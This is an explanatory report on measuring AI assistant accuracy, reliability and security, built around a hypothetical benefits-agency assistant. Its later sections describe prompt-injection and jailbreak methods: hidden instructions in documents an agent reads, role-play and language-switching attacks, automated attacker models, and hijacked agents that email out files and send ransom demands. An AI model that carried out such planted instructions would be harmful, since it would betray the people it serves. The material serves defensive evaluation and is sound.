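The assistant's standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 400), or about 0.98 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 94.1% to 97.9%. If the agency repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

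This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 93.6% to 97.5% here. Both intervals start below the agency's 95% threshold. The assistant has passed if the plan requires 380 right answers out of 400, but not if it requires confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. The assistant would need 389 right answers for the whole Wilson interval to lie above 95%.

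The difference matters because a weaker assistant can score well by chance. One with a true rate of 93% would still reach 380 about 7% of the time. More questions shrink the error bar, but halving it takes four times as many.

A perfect score still needs an error bar, although the simple formula gives one of zero. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. To support a limit of one wrong address in 10,000 changes by testing alone, the agency would need about 30,000 trial changes without a mistake. It could automate these trials against a copy of the database, but they would have to match real requests in variety and difficulty.

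### These questions or all such questions

The intervals above treat the 400 questions as a sample from everything claimants might ask, but sometimes an evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions of the same kind.

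If the agency pays exactly 40 benefit rates and tests one question about each, the test covers every rate, and benchmark accuracy may be the right measure. Its 400 advice questions are only a small sample of the situations claimants bring, so it needs generalised accuracy for advice.

Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy often have the same best estimate, but their uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the score can vary only if the system answers the same question inconsistently. For generalised accuracy, the uncertainty also includes chance in which questions the agency chose. Suppose the assistant always gets 370 of the 400 questions right, always gets 10 wrong and has a 70% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Its expected score is 96%. The table shows how the size of the error bar depends on the test, assuming that a larger set of questions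 would have the same mix.

| Test | Answers to mark | Error bar for these questions | Error bar for all such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 questions, once each | 400 | ±1.0 points | ±1.9 points |
| 400 questions, five times each | 2,000 | ±0.4 points | ±1.7 points |
| 2,000 questions, once each | 2,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.9 points |

New questions are therefore a better use of the marking budget than repeated ones for drawing conclusions about claimants in general. But the agency also needs to repeat some questions, because asking each question once can't show which 20 depend on luck.

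Adding more questions of the same kind also does not reduce other uncertainties. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* analyses 29,923 results from 54 models in 13 harnesses, and separates differences between models from the effects of the benchmark, the tasks and the fit between model and harness. If the agency tests all 2,000 questions in a different harness from the one it will deploy, it will precisely measure a system that claimants won't use.

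#### A model of the model's scores

Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It treats the result on each question as the product of two things: how able the system is and how hard the question is. In its simplest form, for system *m* and question *i*:

log( *p<sub>mi</sub>* / (1 − *p<sub>mi</sub>*) ) = *a<sub>m</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*

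Here *p<sub>mi</sub>* is the chance of a right answer, *a<sub>m</sub>* is the system's ability and *b<sub>i</sub>* is the easiness of the question. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The method estimates how much easiness varies between questions, usually assuming it follows a bell curve centered on zero.

Suppose a system's ability is 3. On a typical question, with *b* = 0, its chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−3</sup>), or about 95%. On a harder question, with *b* = −2, the chance falls to 73%. If the standard deviation of easiness is 2, the generalised accuracy, which is the average chance of success over all questions, is only about 87%, because a hard question can lower a 95% chance far more than an easy one can raise it.

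Exam researchers call a closely related formula the Rasch model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out that a Rasch model is a GLMM in which each person and each question has its own random starting level. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the Rasch model to look for items that a language model passes about half the time. Such items are informative because an item that a model always passes or always fails reveals little about its exact ability.

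The extra precision of a GLMM depends on its assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a question hard for one system is hard for all, which would be wrong if one vendor's model were good at housing rules and bad at disability rules. A GLMM also needs repeated runs or results from several systems, such as the three vendors' products, because if the agency asks one assistant each question once, it can't tell a hard question from bad luck.

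#### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried these methods on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite covers several languages.

According to NIST's *New Report*, the methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond but different error bars. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*, made the error bars for benchmark accuracy too wide. It was valid for generalised accuracy, but repeated trials made the estimate more precise, and the GLMM made it more precise still. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set those questions represent. The higher-scoring model in such a pair may lead only because of which questions were chosen, so a buyer who pays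 more for it may not get a more accurate model.

The GLMM also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimated difficulty. The agency should therefore be careful about leaving questions out of its tests because caseworkers consider them easy.

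The same average score can come from a few hard questions or from results that change between attempts. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", which contains questions about small tables, results for each question tended to be consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. In "Formal Fallacies", which tests whether models can tell if an argument is logically valid, the models were less consistent when they answered the same question again.

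### Why accuracy is not reliability

Two hypothetical agents each succeed on 70% of tasks. Agent A always succeeds on the same 70% and always fails the rest. Agent B has a 70% chance of succeeding each time it attempts any task. If testers run every task five times, A passes 70% of the tasks in all five runs, while B passes about 17% (0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.168).

Agent A fails the same tasks on every run, while agent B might fail any task, including one it passed yesterday. Developers can't tell them apart from a single run, but the two need different treatment. Developers can look for what A's failed tasks have in common and send those cases to a person. Trying again may help B if someone can recognise a wrong answer, but it never helps A.

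Like B, the benefits assistant answers inconsistently, though to a lesser degree. With the mix of questions assumed above, its accuracy is 96%, but it gets only about 93% of the questions right in all five runs. If five claimants ask the same one of the 20 unstable questions, there is an 83% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer. Two people in identical circumstances could receive different advice, which is hard for a public agency to defend.

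#### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to measure the four parts of their definition of reliability. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metrics | Calculation | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed | Does the same question get the same verdict every time? |
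| | Types of action; order of actions | 1 minus the average difference between pairs of runs | Does it always check the code before it changes the address? |
| | Use of resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary between runs | Does the same request sometimes cost 50 times as much? |
| Robustness | Faults; changed environment; reworded prompts | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 | Does it cope if the claims database writes dates differently? |
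| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy | When it is 80% confident, is it right 80% of the time? |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has higher confidence than a random failure | Can it tell which answers a caseworker should check? |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)<sup>2</sup> | Do both of these hold together? |
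| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | How often does it skip the code? |
| | Severity of harm | 1 minus the average severity when it breaks a rule | Is the result a small delay or a stolen payment? |

The formula for outcome consistency gives agent A a perfect 1, because every task has a success rate of 0 or 1. Agent B's long-run score is (2 × 0.7 − 1)<sup>2</sup>, or 0.16. With only five runs per task, though, B would score about 0.33 on average, because a few runs can look consistent by chance. Even an agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would average 0.2. The agency should therefore compare consistency scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

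The robustness metrics measure how much performance drops, so a bad agent can score well. An agent that gets 40% of questions right both under normal conditions and when the wording changes scores 1. One that falls from 95% to 85% scores about 0.89, although it is far more useful.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a broken rule and its average severity. An assistant that breaks a rule in 2% of conversations with a medium severity of 0.5 scores 0.99. So does one that breaks a rule in 1% of conversations with the maximum severity of 1. The safety score can therefore hide rare disasters, even though the researchers keep it out of their overall average. The agency should report how often the assistant breaks a rule separately from how severe the results are.

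#### How they ran the study

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) described results for 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs. The study's later version, published at a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which were released in April and May 2026. It also corrects an earlier preprint's description of how outcome consistency was calculated, so it is the version to cite.

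The researchers used the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. They ran each task five times. They also had a language model reword each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They renamed and reformatted the data that tools returned. To simulate technical trouble, they made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, though a retry could succeed. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the transcripts for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check.

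#### Reliability lagged behind capability

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search.

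Consistency was the weakest area. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar types of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

Most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A test team of engineers might easily miss this, because it would naturally concentrate on technical faults. The agency can collect realistic wordings from claimants' old emails.

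Recent models had become better at estimating their average success rate but not always at recognising which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which answers to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. This is a problem if the assistant is meant to answer when it is confident and pass other cases to a caseworker. The agency has to test that rule on its own questions before relying on it.

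The newest models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and serious ones were rare.

#### How far to trust the finding

The trend across models is better evidence than the gap between any two. With only 26 tasks, a measured accuracy of 70% has an error bar of about ±18 points as an estimate of accuracy on such tasks in general, and running each task five times doesn't shrink it much. The two benchmarks also cover only a small part of what agents do, and the researchers tried just one harness on each. The safety results rely on a language model as judge.

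Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and the researchers set it to zero where they could. They acknowledge that this may overstate the consistency of an agent that runs at a higher setting. The agency should test at whatever setting claimants will get.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a good enough model would also be reliable, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Their data include no model released after May 2026, so they can't show whether reliability has continued to lag. A new model may be much more consistent, but a buyer would have to test that rather than infer it from a higher accuracy score.

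Four dimensions may also be too few. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. For the address tool, recoverability could mean staff can restore the old address before the next letter goes out.

How reliable an AI system must be depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be useful to a person who reviews its output but unacceptable when it acts alone. The assistant's advice to a caseworker and to a claimant could therefore need different reliability thresholds, even if the words are identical.

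### Reporting a claim that the evidence supports

For the third stage in its draft, NIST asks evaluators to report uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual questions and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further by making repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting, and by having evaluators report how much results vary between runs and how bad the worst failures are. The researchers were promoting their own framework, but the two agents above show why a single run isn't enough.

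The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers needed full transcripts to identify wrong refunds as the most common violation. The agency can't publish real claimants' conversations, but it could release transcripts of its scripted tests.

For the assistant, a supportable claim might read: "In March, version 1.4 answered 96% of 400 benefit questions correctly, averaged over five runs, with a 95% interval of 94% to 98% for questions of this kind. For 93% of the questions, its answer was correct in all five runs. The questions came from telephone logs and were all in English." The last sentence shows that the result doesn't cover people who never phone or who write in another language.

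#### Results for different groups

NFHA and 17 other civil-society groups argue that AI 800-2 neglects discrimination. They see the problem mainly in the first stage, because even a well-run evaluation misses a harm that nobody chose to measure. They asked NIST to recommend testing for disparate treatment, in which a system responds differently to identical requests from people of different groups, and for disparate impact, in which the same treatment leads to worse outcomes for one group. They also want new benchmarks for housing, lending and other areas covered by civil-rights law, and separate results for each protected group.

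Some of their requests, such as monitoring after release, go beyond a guide to automated benchmarks, and NIST's draft concentrates on capabilities. But fairness depends partly on whether a capability works for everyone, and an average doesn't show this. Suppose 40 of the agency's 400 questions came from people with limited English. The assistant could get 352 of the other 360 right (98%) but only 32 of these 40 (80%), and its overall score would still be 384 out of 400, or 96%.

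The agency can test for disparate treatment by sending the same question several times, changing only the claimant's name, and comparing the answers. Repetition is essential because an inconsistent assistant will sometimes give two people different answers by chance. To test for disparate impact, the agency needs questions in the words that each group uses.

Results for small groups also have wide error bars. With 32 right answers out of 40, the Wilson interval runs from about 65% to 90%, so the agency would know that something was probably wrong but not how serious it was. To measure a rate near 80% to within five points, the agency would need about 250 questions from that group, even if the group makes up only a tenth of its claimants.

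## Measuring robustness and security

The 400 benefit questions show how the assistant performs under normal conditions. The agency also has to find out how it copes with accidents and with attacks, which need different tests and different arithmetic. (As before, all figures for the assistant are invented.)

### Why averages suit accidents but not attacks

Suppose there are 1,000 common ways to ask the assistant to change an address without a one-time code. Many of these requests are innocent, because people lose their phones. Version A always refuses 999 of the wordings and always complies with the other one. Version B complies 2% of the time, whatever the wording. If claimants choose their wording at random, A wrongly changes an address in 0.1% of these requests and B in 2%, so A looks twenty times better.

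A fraudster would search for the one wording that beats A, and that wording works every time. Against B, no wording works better than another. A fraudster succeeds against B only about 6% of the time if the address tool locks after three attempts. B is therefore safer against attackers, even though its average is worse.

The agency therefore wants the average failure rate for accidents, weighted by how often each condition occurs. For attacks, it wants the failure rate under the worst input an attacker could find with a given amount of time, money and access. An average over a list of attacks mostly reflects which attacks testers chose. If they add 50 weak attacks to 50 strong ones, the measured rate may halve even though the assistant is no safer.

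NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), also contrasts average-case performance (accuracy) with worst-case performance (robustness). It uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand attacks, which other authors call security. A buyer who sees a "robustness score" should therefore ask whether the testers added typing errors to the inputs or attacked the system.

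### Testing one change at a time

A perturbation test measures robustness by repeating the same tasks with one change to the input or the surroundings. The agency could make three copies of its 400 questions, then add misspellings to the first, rephrase the second in claimants' own words, and combine each question in the third with an unrelated one. It can check its logs to see how often real messages have these features.

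| Change | Correct answers | Drop | Share of real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | – | 60% |
| Misspellings | 94% | 2 points | 25% |
| Claimants' own wording | 90% | 6 points | 10% |
| Two questions in one message | 80% | 16 points | 5% |

Weighting the rows by the last column gives an expected accuracy of 94.1% in live use, just under the 95% that the plan requires. The calculation assumes that each message has only one of these features. The agency should still report every row, because the average hides the problem with double questions, which developers could fix by having the assistant answer one question at a time. It should also report the scores beside the drops, because a system that starts with a low score has less room to drop.

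#### Separating the change from chance

Because both tests use the same questions, the agency can compare them question by question. In the rewording test, the assistant got 360 answers right instead of 384. It lost 30 that it had answered correctly before and gained 6 that it had previously got wrong. If *b* is the number lost, *c* the number gained and *n* the number of questions, the standard error of the drop is:

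√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)<sup>2</sup>/*n* ) / *n*

The standard error of the drop is about 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 9 points. If testers treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the interval would be wider and they might miss a small but real decline.

Some answers would have changed even without the rewording. The assistant answers about 20 of the 400 questions inconsistently, so asking every question again with the original wording would lose about four correct answers and gain about four others. The agency needs this control run, or it will attribute ordinary inconsistency to the new wording.

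#### Changes that alter the right answer

A perturbation must leave the correct answer unchanged, but automatic perturbations don't always do so. A program that inserts typing errors could turn "carer" into "career", or savings of 6,000 into 16,000. Caseworkers should check a sample of the altered questions before anyone counts the results.

When a tool fails, the correct behaviour changes. If the claims database is down, the assistant can't change a claimant's address and should tell the claimant so. Testers could run 200 address changes against a copy of the database that sometimes doesn't reply, sometimes returns a garbled record and sometimes reports success without saving anything. They would count how many addresses ended up correct and how often the assistant correctly told the claimant whether the change was saved. An assistant that completes 150 changes and reports the other 50 as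 failures is better than one that completes 170 but reports that all 200 succeeded.

Testers should also vary the strength of each change. Accuracy might fall steadily as they corrupt 2%, 5% and 10% of the letters, or stay level up to 5% and then drop sharply. A single test at 2% would not distinguish the two patterns, and the second is more dangerous for claimants who write with difficulty.

### Proving that an answer can't change

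However many perturbations the agency tries, it tests only a sample of them. For some models, mathematics can cover all the inputs near a given one. A model *f* is locally robust around an input *x*<sub>0</sub>, within a distance *ε*, if:

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) for every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*<sub>0</sub>‖ ≤ *ε*

In words, the output stays the same for every input within the set distance. For an X-ray classifier, the distance could be the largest change in any pixel's brightness.

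A tiny model flags an application for review when 2*x*<sub>1</sub> − 3*x*<sub>2</sub> + 1 is above zero. For the inputs 0.5 and 0.4, the result is 0.8, so the model flags the application. If neither input moves by more than *ε*, the result can fall by at most 2*ε* + 3*ε*, or 5*ε*. As long as *ε* is below 0.16, the decision can't change for any of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

A neural network has many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them. A program can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit could take, then feed those ranges into the next layer. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary, the program has proved local robustness. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. The ranges grow too wide because the program assumes every unit reaches its worst value at once, which may be impossible. Exact methods avoid this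 problem, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, an international standard from 2023, explains how to choose and apply formal methods. An organisation still has to decide which changes in input its model must tolerate, and how large they can be. For example, a proof that covers brightness changes of up to 1% does not show that a model is robust to images from a hospital's new scanner that are 5% darker.

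#### Why language models resist this approach

These proofs work best on small networks with numerical inputs. Vassilev and colleagues note that formal methods are expensive even in established fields such as avionics, where they are used mostly because of regulation. They call for more research so that the methods can handle the operations, size and frequent changes of today's large models.

Robustness is harder to measure for text, because a small change in spelling can greatly change the meaning. Adding one digit to a claimant's savings should sometimes change a system's answer, and a system that kept the same answer in those cases would be formally robust but wrong. Two sentences can also mean the same thing while sharing hardly any words. Researchers can measure distance between the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words, but most lists near a given one don't correspond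 to any actual text, and the list for a good paraphrase may be far away.

Trying every nearby text isn't feasible either. A message of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, has about 2.8 billion variants that differ in exactly three places. The agency would also have to define "the same output" for a system that phrases its answers differently each time. Even a proof for all 400 test questions would not cover new questions.

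The agency would do better to apply formal methods to the address tool. The agency can have the tool check the one-time code itself and reject any request without a valid one, whatever text the model sends. Because the tool is a short, conventional program, engineers can verify that property thoroughly. Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. The check would not stop a fraudster who phones a claimant and persuades her to read out her code, so the agency still has to test the whole service.

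### What an attack test has to cover

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. For AI that generates text or images, they list four attacker goals, which the agency can use to check its test plan.

| Attacker's goal | What could happen to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Availability: stop others from using the system | Requests that keep it busy for so long that claimants get no reply |
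| Integrity: make it serve the attacker's purpose | It sends a stranger's letters to the fraudster, or quotes a false savings limit |
| Privacy: obtain restricted information | It reveals another person's claim or its own confidential instructions |
| Misuse: get around the owner's restrictions | It writes convincing letters for a benefit scam |

The attacker may control up to four things: the messages sent to the assistant, the resources it reads, its training data and the model itself. Anyone can send the assistant messages. Someone who controls a resource it reads can attack without messaging it, for example by hiding an instruction in a charity's guide that the agency copies into its rule store. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. The attacker would probably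 have to reach the training data or the model through the vendor or the vendor's suppliers. The agency can't test much of that, so it should ask the vendor for evidence.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box, where they can only use the system as the public does, to white-box, where they know everything about it, including its defences. Black-box attacks are the most practical, but white-box tests come closer to the worst case. The agency can't show its testers the inside of a rented model, but it can show them the assistant's instructions and filters and the address tool's settings. A real attacker might learn some of this by tricking the assistant into repeating its instructions.

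Testers also need more than one technique. They can ask the model to play a character who has no rules, write the request in code or in a less common language, or begin innocently and escalate over several messages. They can also automate the search with three models. The first proposes an attack, the second is the target, and the third judges the target's reply. The first then uses the result to improve its next attempt. Attacks developed this way on one model sometimes work on others, including ones their makers keep private.

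The catalogue covers attacks that exploit how AI learns and processes data. It excludes conventional attacks on the surrounding platform, such as stealing an administrator's password, which existing security guidance covers. The agency needs to test for both kinds of attack, because a fraudster who can log in to the claims database doesn't need to trick the assistant.

### What an attack success rate means

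The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The figure is close to meaningless without a description of the test.

| What to report | Example for the assistant | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's goal | Change a stranger's address | Making the assistant swear is easier and less harmful |
| Knowledge and access | Testers knew the filters but could only type messages | Someone who can plant text in the rule store has another route |
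| Number of attempts | Up to 20 for each test account; any success counts | One attempt per account would give a lower rate |
| Effort | Two experienced testers for ten days, with an automated attack program | An hour with a public list of attacks would probably find less |
| Severity | Letters about payments go to a fraudster until staff notice | The same rate could describe a nuisance or a theft |

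The report should also state the version tested, which safeguards were on and how testers recognised a success. For the address tool, testers should again check the database, because the assistant may make a change even when it appears to refuse.

Attack success rates can be calculated per attack or per environment, and the choice can matter as much as the number of successes. Anthropic tested its browser extension by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and counted successes as a share of the attacks that the model encountered. It reported a rate of 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, down from 7.6% with the old ones. If the model encountered all 100 attacks in every environment, 1.4% means an average of 1.4 successes per environment. Those successes could all have come from a few badly defended environments, or the attacker could have succeeded once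 or twice in every one. An organisation that wants to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed needs the share of environments with at least one success.

#### One attempt and many

An attacker with an independent 1% chance per attempt has, as noted earlier, about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In general, for a chance *p* per attempt and *k* attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

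1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once passes 50% at the 69th attempt and 95% at the 299th. An automated program could make that many attempts in minutes unless something slows it down.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's success. Suppose an attacker tries 100 test accounts once each and gets into one. If every account has a 1% chance of being compromised on each attempt, 100 attempts on each account will compromise about 63 of them. If instead one account has a fault that always lets the attacker in and the other 99 are immune, 100 attempts on each will still compromise only one. When targets differ in difficulty, repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts from the average success rate.

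Published results show this pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. VentureBeat cites the February 2026 system card (the developer's published account of its testing) for Claude Opus 4.6, in which attacks on the model working through a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be almost 100%.

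An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Defenders can make later attempts harder, for instance by locking an account after three failures, but a fraudster with 50 stolen accounts can start again on each one. Nobody can calculate these effects from a single-attempt rate, so testers should measure success at several numbers of attempts, including the number that the live system would really allow.

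### How new attacks changed a result in 2025

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment from January 2025, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces, to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, such as dealing with email, and came across data containing a hidden instruction to do something harmful. The agent counted as hijacked if it carried out that instruction.

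The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks aimed at this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases on tasks that the testers had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the three other workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular organisation. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would have thought the model fairly safe.

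In a separate analysis of five harmful instructions, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. The five differed greatly in severity. One only had the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, while another had it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand. CAISI argues that evaluators should report each task separately, because a low success rate for stealing data may still pose a greater risk than a high one for the harmless email.

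#### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

The same thing can happen to any defence that developers test only against a fixed set of attacks. Developers know the public attacks and can train models and filters to recognise them, whereas an attacker looks for what the finished defence misses. Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries an unforeseen attack. They want researchers to try to break the defences they propose. The agency can keep a fixed set of old attacks to check that repaired faults haven't returned, but it shouldn't use the score on that set as a measure of security.

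Competitions bring in more attackers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, though success rates differed sharply and more capable models weren't always harder to attack. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse wasn't true. An agency with little money for testing should therefore collect attacks that have beaten resistant models. If a vendor collects its attacks from less resistant models, its test may be too easy.

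A defence can also score well by making the system useless. A filter that blocked every message containing the word "address" would stop many attacks on the address tool, but it would also block most claimants trying to report a move. Vassilev and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy and resistance to attack together to show whether a new defence has improved one at the expense of the other. Reports on the assistant should show each attack success rate beside the share of genuine address changes that went through with the same safeguards on.

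### Prompt-injection results in 2026

Published attack success rates fell markedly during 2026, at least for the best models. Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, the model's system card gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios for browser agents. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5 above, because the attacks may also have differed.

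How often attacks succeed still depends heavily on their route. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed directly into the chat and higher ones when attacks came through tools and outside content. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, but in the graphical interface attackers got through 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. The benefits agency would learn little from the coding result, because its assistant doesn't write code. It should look for tests in which the model reads documents and uses a tool that changes records.

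Not every new model improves in every respect. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this beneath a reassuring headline. Yet Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in Gray Swan's test. Both findings can be true if resistance improved in some settings and declined in others, which is a reason to read the detailed results before replacing a model.

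### What "no successful attack found" supports

The result for Opus 5 in browsers is impressive, but it doesn't show that the true attack success rate is zero. With no successes in 129 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3/129, or 2.3%. This limit assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the tested ones, but attackers will look for different kinds of attacks.

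Alignment tests examine whether a model acts as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in these tests does not establish reliability across settings. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not show how long an attacker would need to find that prompt, which is what a defender needs to know in practice.

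A finding of "no successful attack" therefore describes how much effort the system withstood. The agency could write: "Two experienced testers who knew the assistant's instructions and filters spent ten days trying to change a stranger's address in version 1.4. They made 6,000 attempts and did not succeed." An executive can compare this effort with what likely attackers would put in. Ten days of skilled work may be more than most petty fraudsters would spend, but an organised gang that could redirect thousands of payments might spend months. Vassilev and colleagues argue for testing before release on the same grounds, since closing off the easier routes can make an attack require more resources than many attackers will commit.

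The weight the finding deserves also depends on the testers' skill, which the agency can check. An engineer could plant ten weaknesses of varying difficulty in a copy of the assistant without telling the testers. Their failure to find anything in the real version is much stronger evidence of its security if they find nine of the planted weaknesses than if they find only three. The check is limited because the engineer can only plant weaknesses that somebody has already thought of.

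### Scoring the severity of AI weaknesses

When testers find a weakness, the agency has to decide how urgently to fix it. Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. CVSS suits a fault in a particular piece of code, which an engineer can reproduce, correct and mark as closed.

Weaknesses in AI are harder to count and assess. If 40 wordings get the assistant to skip the code, the agency might count one vulnerability or 40. Each wording may work only some of the time, and blocking all 40 may leave thousands of others. The damage also depends on what the assistant can do. A trick that produces a rude reply from a chatbot could redirect someone's payments if the same model had a tool for changing addresses.

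OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to deal with some of these problems. Version 0.8 of OWASP's system starts from the CVSS score and adds an amount for what the agent can do. Assessors rate ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, including how freely the agent acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions. The formula is:

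AIVSS = ( *C* + (10 − *C*) × *F*/10 × *T* ) × *M*

*C* is the CVSS score and *F* is the sum of the ten factors. *T* is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the weakness, 0.97 if someone has shown that it can be exploited and 0.5 if exploitation is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

Suppose the trick for skipping the code has a CVSS score of 5.0, the ten factors add up to 4, testers have shown that the trick works, and there are no effective safeguards. The overall score is 5 + 5 × 0.4 × 0.97, or about 6.9, which is "medium". If another assessor thinks the assistant's decisions are harder to trace from its logs and raises one factor from 0.5 to 1, the score becomes 7.2, which is "high" and changes the priority of the repair.

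Strong safeguards also lower the score considerably. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor, but strong safeguards would reduce the first assessor's result to 4.6, below the CVSS score of 5.0. A weakness with strong safeguards cannot score above 6.7, so it cannot rate higher than "medium", however much damage it could do. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. Until then, assessors should be cautious about calling a safeguard strong, particularly if they have tested it only against old attacks.

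OWASP warns users not to average the scores of different weaknesses, because an increase from 5 to 6 isn't the same increase in harm as one from 9 to 10. The warning is sound, but the formula adds up ten ratings that have the same problem. The formula also has no direct input for a measured attack success rate, so the agency should record that rate, and the number of attempts it is based on, next to the score.

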